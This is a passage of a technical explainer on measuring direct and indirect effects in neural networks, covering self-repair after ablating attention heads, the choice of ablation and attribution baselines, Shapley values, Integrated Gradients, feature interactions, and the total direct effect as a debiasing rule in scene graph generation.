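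One cause of self-repair is the final normalisation, which scales up the remaining logits when removing a head reduces the norm of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda saw this with a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. That model runs attention and MLP layers in parallel, so only the final normalisation can respond to the removal of such a head. They count the change as self-repair because they measure direct effects with the normalisation scale frozen. If they recomputed the scale, the change would be part of the TDE.

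In many layers, normalisation made up for an average of around 30% of a head's direct effect on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and they advise against treating the figure as precise. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that normalisation explains up to around 30% of the *self-repair*, which is a different quantity. In the example above, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15 logits, or half of the repair, while 30% of the repair is 0.09 logits.

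A second cause is erasure by individual neurons, a few of which can account for much of the repair. The final feed-forward layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of the cases examined, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of a particular head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of tokens.

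### Backup heads in the name task

Researchers first noticed self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John". In "Interpretability in the Wild", Wang and colleagues identified three heads, the *name movers*, that copy the correct name to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, began to copy the name. Heads that normally suppress the correct name also did so less.

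Self-repair does not require dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. The Chinchilla model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout and still repaired itself. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout was responsible, and it may have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2, since a network trained with it might learn to tolerate missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda offer another explanation. They found that the backup heads copy names in some ordinary text, and also when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Several heads may be able to do the same task, with the first one to do it also removing the cue that later ones respond to. Rushing and Nanda call this the iterative inference hypothesis and present it as speculative, noting, for instance, that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, don't seem to be subject to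 self-repair.

Backup heads are easy to miss when heads are ablated one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the name movers, to see whether the eight documented backups would rank highest. It scored each ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head (0.5 is chance). Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model scored 0.60, while ranking them by how much that effect grew after the name movers were removed scored 0.94. A ranking by TDE would probably miss the backups too, since they copy little in the clean run.

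### Self-repair in later and larger models

These results come from models that date from 2023 or earlier. More recent studies have extended them to newer open models, though not to the largest commercial ones. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the name task and split the gap between the TDE and the TE exactly into three parts. They set the outputs of heads that retrieve the correct name to zero, added up the direct contributions this removed, and compared the sum with the actual drop in the logit difference. In GPT-2 XL, with ten heads ablated, the network restored 0.97 logits:

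| Source of the repair | Logits |
|---|---|
| Heads that suppress the favoured name, suppressing it less | 0.32 |
| Net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers | 0.51 |
| Normalisation | 0.14 |

They then compared six Pythia models after removing a direct effect of roughly 0.8 logits from each. To see how much the responding heads mattered, they repeated the ablation with these heads fixed at their clean-run outputs at the answer position. In the next table, a negative drop means that the ablation improved the output.

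| Model | Direct effect removed | Drop when everything responds | PIE | Drop with backup heads frozen | Drop with suppression heads frozen too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | −0.86 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −1.02 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | −0.78 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | −0.41 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | −0.27 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | −0.27 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

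The smallest model more than made up for the loss, while the largest restored about a third of it. One reason is that the largest model had less suppression to reduce. In the clean run, its suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 0.2, compared with 1.1 in the smallest.

Freezing also revealed responses that don't show up in the net figures. In the 12B model, the direct effects of the later heads outside the suppression group rose by only 0.07 logits in total, but freezing the backup heads increased the drop by 0.30. Some responses may have cancelled others in the sum, and a head's response can also reduce the drop indirectly by changing what the components after it do.

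The drop would have equalled the direct effect if the researchers had frozen every later component and the normalisation scale. Freezing only some of them does not necessarily bring the drop closer to the direct effect. With both groups frozen, the drop exceeded the direct effect in four of the six models, because the parts that could still respond increased the drop on balance.

Gupta and colleagues used a single task and a zero baseline for this comparison, so repair may not decline with size in other settings. The amount a network restores could also depend on the value that replaces a head's output.

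### Mechanism or artefact

Rushing and Nanda raise the possibility that repair is a side effect of ablation, which can put a network into a state that no input would produce. The repair that comes from normalisation looks like such a side effect, and they suspect that other instances may be too. They suggest freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation.

Artificial outputs are only part of the explanation, however. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues left ten retrieval heads of the 410M model running but rounded their weights to 4-bit numbers, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. The network therefore compensated for heads that still computed their own outputs, although damaged weights can also produce unfamiliar states.

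Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026) argue that apparent repair is a permanent opposition that ablation merely relieves. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for over half of the effect on the verdict.

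The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their clean-run values towards their values on the counterpart. They describe each setting as a *dose*, which is 1 at the clean-run value, 0 halfway and −1 at the counterpart's value. At every dose, they measured how much later neurons and other small units contributed to the verdict. A unit that switches on when the core fails should contribute a constant amount until the signal is weak enough, and then more. The measurements instead fell roughly on straight lines,

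$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \gamma \times \text{dose} ,$$

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate ones fairly well, explaining between 65% and 91% of the variance depending on the model. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which the paper calls *counterweights*. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that the researchers checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure. Moving a neuron to a value from another prompt need not shorten the residual stream in the way that removing a whole head does.

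These results are evidence against a sudden emergency response, at least on this task. They fit the example in which B always removed nine tenths of whatever A added. B's response in that example is a real mechanism and gives a negative PIE, but it isn't a reaction to damage.

But a negative slope doesn't establish that a unit opposed the core in the clean run. A backup that contributes nothing at dose 1 and steadily more as the dose falls also has a negative slope. The counterweights featured in the paper did oppose the verdict in the clean run, which supports the interpretation in their case. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes, and Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup was also a release. Supporting that conclusion requires the heads' clean-run contributions as well as their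 slopes. The researchers also chose candidate units whose outputs included truth-related words, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other units.

### The mean baseline and the size of the repair

On this scale, every replacement value is a dose, and the data determine which one. Take an invented neuron whose average over a dataset is 2.2:

| Clean-run value | Value on the counterpart | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
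|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.2 |
| 2.1 | 1.9 | −20 | 2 |

Zero ablation pushes the neuron past its counterpart's value in both rows, and very far past it in the second. Mean ablation does much better in the first row, where it nearly removes the difference between true and false. In the second row, it moves the neuron in the opposite direction and strengthens the original signal. Ahmad and colleagues note that in real data, mean ablation is neutral on average if a dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but it can still cause a large change in pairs with a small difference.

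The baseline therefore affects how much self-repair researchers measure. But if a later component always cancels a fixed share of an earlier one's contribution, changing the baseline scales the TDE and the repair equally, so the repaired share stays the same. Researchers can compute this share with mean, zero and resample ablation. If the results differ widely, the response is more complicated than cancelling a fixed share, and unnatural activation values may be part of the reason.

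A mean baseline does not remove the side effect of normalisation. Rushing and Nanda compared the three methods on one head of Pythia-160M, again using the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. The normalisation scale shrank on 100% of tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. Mean ablation may shrink the scale more often than resample ablation because averaged outputs tend to be short vectors.

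These difficulties affect the TE, and so any PIE that a researcher computes from it, but not a TDE with a frozen scale.

### Freezing suspected mediators in an astronomy model

The PIE covers all mediators at once. To find out whether particular heads carry an effect, one can freeze only those heads and see how much of the effect disappears. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* with AION-1, a transformer trained on observations of galaxies. They used it to predict redshift from brightness measurements and images. Redshift is the stretching of a galaxy's light, which indicates the galaxy's distance.

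Head 3 in the first of the model's twelve blocks was unusually important. Setting its output to zero lowered $R^2$, the share of variance in redshift that the predictions explain, by 0.108 among the dustiest fifth of galaxies. With eleven blocks after it, the head might work mainly by passing information to a few later heads. Screening all 144 heads and then running ablations identified four candidates for these later heads, in blocks 2 and 5.

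Zhang and colleagues then removed Head 3 again while holding these four heads at their clean-run outputs. They defined the mediated fraction as

$$M = 1 - \frac{\text{loss in } R^2 \text{ with the four heads frozen}}{\text{loss in } R^2 \text{ with all heads free}} .$$

$M$ would be 1 if the four heads carried the whole effect, because freezing them would prevent the loss, and it should be 0 if they carried none of it. The result was 0.030, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.064.

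That figure is hard to interpret alone, because freezing a head changes the computation even if the head carries none of the effect. The researchers therefore repeated the test with four control heads from the same blocks, chosen for their small estimated influence on the prediction. Freezing these heads gave −0.041 (interval −0.051 to −0.032), which means the loss became about 4% worse. A negative value makes no sense as a share of an effect, but it roughly indicates how far freezing alone can move $M$, and the 0.030 for the suspected heads is no larger than that.

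A separate test removed Head 3's output from the input of one later head at a time. The outputs of the four suspected heads changed by 79% to 105% of their original size, but no single connection accounted for more than about 7% of Head 3's effect on the prediction. A large response in a later component is therefore weak evidence that it mediates an earlier component's effect.

Although $M$ is low, the other 97% of the effect may not be direct, because the feed-forward layers and all the other later heads could still respond. Zhang and colleagues note that many weak connections could jointly carry the effect. Measuring Head 3's TDE relative to a mean baseline would require freezing everything between the head and the readout, and replacing the head's output with its average instead of zero.

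## Attribution to input features

An attention head has mediators because later components use its output. A network's input features do not affect one another in this way. For example, if a network predicts a day's bicycle rentals from the season and the temperature, changing the season input leaves the temperature input unchanged. Replacing one feature with its mean and keeping the others therefore gives a direct effect without freezing any mediators.

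The effect is direct only with respect to the other features. Every layer of the network still responds to the change, so the same number is a total effect if we count the layers as mediators.

In reality, however, the season affects the temperature. The season's total effect would be the change in the network's prediction if the season were different and the temperature changed with it. A feature's direct and total effects differ only if one assumes such causal links between features.

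*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay et al., 2019) assumes that input features do not cause one another, though they may share a common cause. It argues that this suits images, because someone could paint over one patch without changing the pixels next to it. The assumption fails when a network's output at one step becomes its input at the next. For example, when a language model writes a sentence, changing an early word could change the words that follow.

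### Linear models and Shapley values

The simplest case is a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. If we replace $x_i$ with its mean and hold the other features fixed, all the other terms cancel, and the total direct effect (TDE) is

$$w_i\,(x_i - E[X_i]) .$$

A feature's effect has the same form as a component's effect on a transformer's logits when the normalisation scale is frozen. The effects of all the features sum to $f(x) - E[f(X)]$, the amount by which this output exceeds the average output.

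A feature's credit therefore depends on how unusual its value is. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) discuss the function $x_1 + x_2$, where each feature is 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability $p$, and the second with probability $q$. When both are 2, the first gets credit $1 - p$ and the second gets $1 - q$. Earlier critics objected that equal values should get equal credit when the function is symmetric. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value further from its mean does more to make the output unusual.

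The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, is another way to share out the difference from the average. One starts with every feature unknown and reveals them one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected output when its turn comes, and one averages this credit over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and there are $n$ features, then

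$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big] .$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. In a linear model with independent features,

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j E[X_j] .$$

Revealing feature $i$ replaces $w_i E[X_i]$ with $w_i x_i$ and changes nothing else, so its credit is $w_i(x_i - E[X_i])$ regardless of the order in which features are revealed. The Shapley value is the average of this credit over all orders, so it equals the TDE.

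### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

If the features are correlated, knowing one of them changes what we should expect of the others. We then have to decide whether $v(S)$ should take this into account:

$$v_{\text{overall}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})] , \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] .$$

Missing features can be drawn from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features, or from their distribution given the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods agree only when the features are independent.

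Janzing and colleagues argue for the overall distribution with a function that ignores one of its inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The two features always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output exceeds its average by ½. Using the overall distribution attributes the full ½ to the first feature. Using the conditional distribution attributes ¼ to each, because $x_2$ reveals $x_1$ when it is learned first. The second feature then gets credit even though the function never uses it.

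In their general argument, Janzing and colleagues distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The real features may depend on one another in any way, but a user can change one number and leave the rest alone. This intervention breaks the dependence, so the remaining inputs keep their marginal distribution. The popular SHAP software had defined its values with the conditional distribution and used the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal distribution was the right one to use and that attempts to bring the approximation closer to the conditional definition were mistaken.

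They also ran experiments on simulated data and smartphone movement data, in which the overall distribution came closer than the conditional distribution to the attributions they took as correct for linear models, $w_i(x_i - E[X_i])$. The overall distribution gives these values by construction, so the experiments show how far the conditional values depart from this standard but don't show that the standard is right.

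In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) want explanations to reflect causes in the world. They point out that drawing missing features from their overall distribution can capture only direct effects, so a root cause such as a genetic marker gets no credit for its effects through other features. Their *causal Shapley values* instead let the missing features respond to an intervention on the known ones.

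They illustrate this with two days at 13°C, one in winter and one in autumn. To add numbers, suppose the network predicts 10 more rentals per degree and ignores the season. The average temperature is 12°C over the year, 4°C in winter and 15°C in autumn. On both days the network predicts 10 more rentals than its yearly average.

| Method | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
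|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall distribution | 0 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Causal, averaged over both orders | −40 | +50 | +15 | −5 |
| Causal, season always first | −80 | +90 | +30 | −20 |

Explanations based on the overall distribution are the same for both days, even though 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. The causal values reflect this difference. Heskes and colleagues say the choice between the two causal versions depends on context. They suggest that people judging a sequence of events may prefer to credit the root cause, as in the last row.

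Heskes and colleagues also reject the plain conditional distribution, because it treats all correlations alike. If the season determines both the temperature and a hotel's occupancy, conditioning on the temperature credits it with the season's effect, although changing the temperature would not change the season. They therefore agree with the other paper that one should intervene rather than condition, but disagree about whether to intervene on the network's input or on the world.

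Intervening directly on the input is the right way to find out which inputs a network uses, and the TDE relative to a mean baseline does this. Someone who wants to know what to change in the world needs the causal version of attribution, which requires a diagram of what causes what. Any mistake in the diagram will carry over into the attributions. Sampling from the overall distribution also has a drawback, since it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a winter day with a July temperature. Researchers still argue for using causal context, for example in *cc-Shapley* (2026).

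### Integrated Gradients

For a nonlinear network, the effect of a feature depends on the values of the others. The method of *Integrated Gradients*, from Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with this by moving all the features together in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. It averages the gradient for each feature along the way and multiplies it by the feature's total change:

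$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In a linear model the gradient is always $w_i$, so with the mean as the baseline, the attribution to feature $i$ is again $w_i(x_i - E[X_i])$.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the network's prediction is close to zero, such as a black image or, for text, an all-zero word vector (embedding). The attributions then divide up the whole output, and a user can ignore the baseline when reading them. The prediction at a mean input isn't generally close to zero, so attributions that use this baseline explain only the difference between the output and $f(\bar{x})$.

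Another method, expected gradients, averages the attributions over many baselines drawn from a dataset. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that these averaged attributions add up to the difference between the output and the *average output* of the baselines. As with components inside a network, this average can differ from the output at the average input.

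### Mean inputs that are not neutral

A baseline is neutral if the model's output for it favours no answer. Even in a linear model, the mean input need not be neutral, because its score is the average score over the reference set. If most messages in a spam filter's reference set are legitimate, the mean message will probably score as legitimate. Attributions relative to the mean message explain why a message looks more like spam than average, not why it crossed the threshold.

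*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) studies classifiers that receive a microscope slide of tissue as embeddings of many small patches. It reports that the dataset mean was a stable baseline but often favoured the dominant class. A zero vector was not neutral either, since it may have an unintended meaning as an embedding. To explain tumour slides, the paper instead uses patches from slides without tumours as the baseline.

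A mean-image baseline also gives no credit to any pixel that matches it, because the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero there. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) shows this for black pixels and a black baseline, notes that it applies to any constant image, and recommends expected gradients as the remedy. With a uniform grey mean, the grey parts of an elephant would get little credit. The TDE has the same limitation. Averaging over many baselines helps only if the network is nonlinear, because in a linear model a pixel at its mean value still gets exactly zero.

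In medicine, a mean image may also show anatomy that no patient has. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue that a baseline for a diseased patient should get a neutral prediction, look like a plausible medical image and stay close to the patient's own image. They used generative models to produce a healthy version of each image, and measured how well the attributions matched the diseased region marked in the data. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. Manometry records pressure in the oesophagus.

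| Baseline for Integrated Gradients | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Mean of all normal images | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Fifty separate normal images | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Healthy version from a variational autoencoder | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

The mean baseline did slightly better than a baseline of zeros on manometry, where disease can appear as missing pressure, which zeros would match. On brain MRI it did much worse, probably because an average brain differs from any one patient's brain almost everywhere, so healthy tissue is also given attribution.

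These scores measure agreement with the marked regions, which may not be the regions the classifier used. Geiger and colleagues checked this by deleting all attributions outside the marked region and then replacing pixels in order of importance. The classifier's confidence did not fall as quickly as expected from an ideal map. They could not tell whether the classifier used information from elsewhere in the image or was disturbed by the replacement pixels.

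Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, define a neutral baseline as the point nearest the input at which the network gives two classes equal probability, and require this point to lie among the training data. Their algorithm starts from an example and moves repeatedly towards random examples of the less probable class, taking smaller steps as the probabilities even out. They tested it only on synthetic data with two classes. The method gives each input its own baseline, so it doesn't compare all inputs with a single standard, as a mean baseline does.

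No single baseline is clearly best in tests on ordinary photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 ImageNet images using DiffID, a score based on inserting and deleting the highest-ranked pixels (higher is better).

| Path from baseline to input | Zero image | Mean image | Blurred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (ordinary Integrated Gradients) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
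| Guided path | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral path | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The best baseline differs from path to path, so the mean cannot be better or worse in general. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve baselines and found that their effects depended on the network. Switching from zeros to the mean colour made attributions somewhat more stable under small input changes in one network (the score fell from 1.60 to 1.41, where lower is better) and much less stable in another (the score rose from 1.07 to 2.74).

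The baseline can matter more than the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to choices that researchers leave unstated, including the reference input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports that in earlier regression studies, Integrated Gradients and SHAP gave almost identical results once both used the same baseline.

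### The average causal effect

Chattopadhyay and colleagues average outputs instead of choosing a baseline input. They define the *average causal effect* of setting feature $i$ to the value $a$ as

$$\text{ACE}_i(a) = E[f \mid do(x_i = a)] - E_{a'}\big[E[f \mid do(x_i = a')]\big] ,$$

where $do(x_i = a)$ stands for an intervention that sets the feature to $a$. The first term is the output averaged over the other features. The second term averages this again over all the values the feature could take. The TDE keeps the other features at their values on the input under study, so it can differ between two inputs with the same $x_i$, whereas the ACE cannot.

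Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider this an advantage. Their example is the function $ab$ with a baseline of 2 for both features. Integrated Gradients gives $a = 3$ a credit of about 3.5 when $b$ is 5, and about 51 when $b$ is 100. They call this misleading because $a$ and its baseline are the same in both cases. But raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output in the first case and 100 in the second, and these are the TDEs. An explanation of one output should reflect that difference, but the ACE describes what a value of $a$ does on average.

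Chattopadhyay and colleagues also use the mean to avoid running the network on many samples for every value of every feature, which would be slow and noisy. They run it on the mean input with $x_i$ set to $a$, then add a correction for curvature. This correction has the same form as the gap between mean ablation and resampling.

Without other information, all values in a feature's range are assumed to be equally likely. This can put the baseline far from the data's mean. For example, if incomes in a dataset range from 0 to 1 million, the baseline for a linear model corresponds to an income of 500,000, and almost everyone's income will seem to lower the output.

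### Interactions between features

Single-feature effects need not add up to the change in the output. Take $f = xy$ with $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, where the features are independent and each has a mean of 1. The output is 6. Replacing $x$ with its mean lowers the output to 2, an effect of 4, and replacing $y$ with its mean lowers it to 3, an effect of 3. These effects add up to 7, but the output is only 5 above its average of 1.

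Writing each feature as its mean plus a deviation shows where the extra 2 comes from:

$$xy = (1 + 2)(1 + 1) = 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 .$$

The first 1 is the average output. The next two terms are what $x$ adds when $y$ is at its mean and what $y$ adds when $x$ is at its mean. The final 2 is the *interaction*, which appears only when both features differ from their means. Setting either feature to its mean removes the interaction, so adding the two TDEs counts it twice.

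| Measure | $x$ | $y$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDE relative to the mean | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Average causal effect over the same distribution | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value, or Integrated Gradients from the mean | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The average causal effect leaves the interaction out. The Shapley value and, in this example, Integrated Gradients give each feature half of it. Their figures add up correctly but do not show how much removing a feature would lower the output.

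MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, extend this to any function of any number of features:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{S} E[\omega_S] .$$

The sum runs over all sets of features $S$, and each expectation averages over the features outside $S$, drawn together from the reference distribution. For the empty set, $\omega_\emptyset = f$, so its term is the average output. For any other set, $\omega_S$ is what remains of $f$ after one subtracts the contributions of all the smaller sets within $S$:

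$$\omega_S = f - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} E_{X_{S \setminus T}}[\omega_T] .$$

For two features, the interaction is therefore

$$\omega_{\{x,y\}} = f(x, y) - E_Y[f(x, Y)] - E_X[f(X, y)] + 2E_X E_Y[f(X, Y)] - E_{(X,Y)}[f(X, Y)] .$$

The last two terms differ in whether $X$ and $Y$ are drawn separately or together. If the features are independent, these terms combine into a single average, and the interaction in the example is $6 - 3 - 2 + 1 = 2$. If $X$ and $Y$ instead had a covariance of 0.5, the average output would rise to 1.5 and the interaction would fall to 1.5. A high $x$ with a high $y$ would then be less surprising, because the two would tend to occur together.

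When the features are independent and one removes a feature by averaging the output over its values, the effect of removing it is the sum of all the terms that include it. Adding up the effects of all the features therefore counts an interaction among three features three times. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved.

In a companion post, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris describe two cases in which interactions dominate. The first is redundancy. If a classifier detects whether a long sentence is in French, replacing any one word with an English word hardly changes the answer, but replacing all of them reverses it. Backup heads are redundant in a similar way. The second is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Changing the second input from 1 to 0 raises the output if the first is 1 and lowers it if the first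 is 0.

The next table shows a simpler version of the French example, with two words and a classifier that outputs 1 if at least one of them is French. Each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Function and input | Each feature alone | Interaction | TDE of each feature | Excess over the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one French word, both French | ¼ | −¼ | 0 | ¼ |
| XOR, inputs 1 and 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

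With two French words, a negative interaction cancels each word's own contribution, so both TDEs are zero even though the words together determine the answer. With XOR, the average causal effects are zero, and each input's TDE equals the output's entire excess over its mean. Heskes and colleagues find Shapley values of ¼ for each input to XOR. Always revealing the first input before the second changes these values to 0 and ½, even when neither input affects the other. Their method of crediting root causes first depends on an order that may be arbitrary.

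A complete decomposition has $2^n$ terms, more than a million for 20 features, so researchers can rarely compute all of it. MacLeod and colleagues suggest a check that takes less computation. They remove several parts together and compare the effect with the sum of the parts' separate effects. If the two differ, the parts interact, although the check doesn't identify which ones. If the two match, the parts may still interact in ways that cancel out.

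## The total direct effect as a prediction rule in scene graph generation

An attribution method explains an output that a network has already produced. One can also use the total direct effect (TDE) to choose the output, by computing the TDE for every possible answer and picking the answer with the highest value. *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training* (Tang, Niu and colleagues, 2020) proposed this rule, with a mean baseline, for a vision task in which networks tend to give vague answers.

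### Vague relations in the training data

A scene graph represents an image as a set of objects and the relations between them. To build one, a network detects the objects and then predicts the relation between each pair. Two objects and their relation form a *triplet*, such as "girl holding racket", an example from *Visual Relationship Detection using Scene Graphs* (Agarwal, Mangal and Vipul, 2020).

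Tang and colleagues used Visual Genome, a dataset of 108,000 images, and kept its 150 most frequent kinds of object and 50 most frequent kinds of relation. Even these 50 differ greatly in frequency. "On" accounts for 34.8% of the relations and "carrying" for 0.3%, according to *A Causal Adjustment Module for Debiasing Scene Graph Generation* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

Some of this imbalance comes from the world, since people carry bags more often than dogs do. Some comes from annotators, who find "beside" easier to label than "eating on". Ordinary speech also contributes, since people more often say that someone is "on" a bike than "riding" it. A network trained on such data tends to answer "on" whether someone is walking, sitting or lying on a beach.

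The same regularities also help the network, because they rule out triplets such as "apple wear hat". Tang and colleagues cite a finding that guessing relations from the classes of the two objects alone comes within 1.5 percentage points of the best models of the time. They therefore wanted to remove the preference for vague relations but keep the knowledge of which relations are plausible.

### Two runs and a subtraction

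Their causal graph has four nodes:

- $I$ is the image, which an object detector turns into boxes and visual features.
- $X$ is the features of the two objects.
- $Z$ is the objects' class labels, which the network predicts from $X$.
- $Y$ is the set of scores for the possible relations.

$X$ and $Z$ both have arrows to $Y$, so the labels mediate the effect of the object features on the relation. A third arrow, from $I$ to $Y$, carries the features of the *union region*, the smallest box that contains both objects. The union region does not depend on $X$, so it stays the same throughout.

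The method needs no retraining:

1. Run the trained network normally and store the relation scores and the labels.
2. Compute the relation scores again with $X$ set to its mean over the training set, but with the original labels.
3. Subtract the second set of scores from the first and choose the relation with the largest difference.

Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a dog standing on a surfboard, for which the ordinary network predicts "on". The second run keeps the labels "dog" and "surfboard" and the surrounding scene but removes the features of this particular dog and board. The dog's straight legs should raise the score of "standing on" more than that of "sitting on", and subtracting the second run's scores from the first's leaves this difference.

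The table below adds invented scores to the example and compares the TDE with the total effect (TE), where the labels change along with the features.

| | on | standing on | sitting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean features, original labels | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean features, labels recomputed | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TDE (first row minus second) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| TE (first row minus third) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

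In the third row, the network's input no longer identifies the objects as a dog and a surfboard. The score of 3.0 for "on" is therefore a general bias toward that word, whatever the objects are, and subtracting the score removes only this bias. Tang and colleagues compare the bias to the constant $b$ in $y = kx + b$. In the second row, "on" scores 2 points higher because the network associates this pair of labels with "on". The TDE removes both the general bias and this association, which changes the answer to "standing on".

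### Results on Visual Genome

Tang and colleagues tested the rule on three existing networks. The figures below are for one of them, MOTIFS, which reads the detected objects in sequence. The version reported here uses *summed fusion*, which computes the relation score by adding three terms, one each for the object features, the labels and the union region.

The usual measure, Recall@100, is the percentage of annotated relations that appear among the network's 100 most confident predictions for an image. *Mean* recall computes this separately for each of the 50 relations and averages the results, so "on" counts no more than "carrying". *Zero-shot* recall counts only triplets that never occur in the training data. In sentence-to-graph retrieval, each caption is used to search for its image among 1,000 images represented only by their scene graphs. The score is the percentage of captions whose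 image is among the first 100 results.

Of the three tasks, predicate classification gives the network the objects' boxes and labels, scene graph classification gives it only the boxes, and scene graph detection gives it neither.

| Recall@100 (%) | Ordinary score | TE | TDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, predicate classification | 15.8 | 29.0 | 29.1 |
| Mean, scene graph classification | 8.5 | 14.0 | 14.9 |
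| Mean, scene graph detection | 6.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Zero-shot, scene graph classification | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Sentence-to-graph retrieval | 39.9 | 49.9 | 53.6 |
| Ordinary recall, predicate classification | 67.9 | 51.7 | 51.4 |

The TDE nearly doubled mean recall for predicate classification, and the other networks showed similar gains. Reweighting, a standard remedy that gives rare relations more weight during training, reached a mean recall of only 21.9 on this task. It matched the TDE on scene graph detection, where both scored 9.8, but its zero-shot recall for scene graph classification fell to 0.1.

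One would expect the TE and the TDE to have exactly the same mean recall in predicate classification, because the task supplies the correct labels, so the labels do not depend on the object features and there is no indirect effect. The figures differ slightly (29.0 and 29.1) because Tang and colleagues replaced the labels with an average label vector to compute the TE. Averaging the labels as well therefore made almost no difference to mean recall.

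The gap between the TE and the TDE is larger where the network predicts the labels itself. In zero-shot scene graph classification, the TE does worse than the ordinary score and the TDE does better. This fits the idea that the TE keeps the network's associations with particular labels, which would cause errors on triplets absent from the training data. But they should also cause errors in zero-shot predicate classification, where the TE scored 18.1 and the TDE 18.2.

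Tang and colleagues also used the pure indirect effect (PIE), the TE minus the TDE, as a score by itself. They regard the PIE as the bias that comes from context, and report that it did worse than the ordinary score. Its mean recall was only 1.4 in predicate classification. In scene graph classification, however, it was 10.6, compared with 8.5 for the ordinary score, so the part of the TE that is left out of the TDE can contain useful information.

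### The fall in ordinary recall

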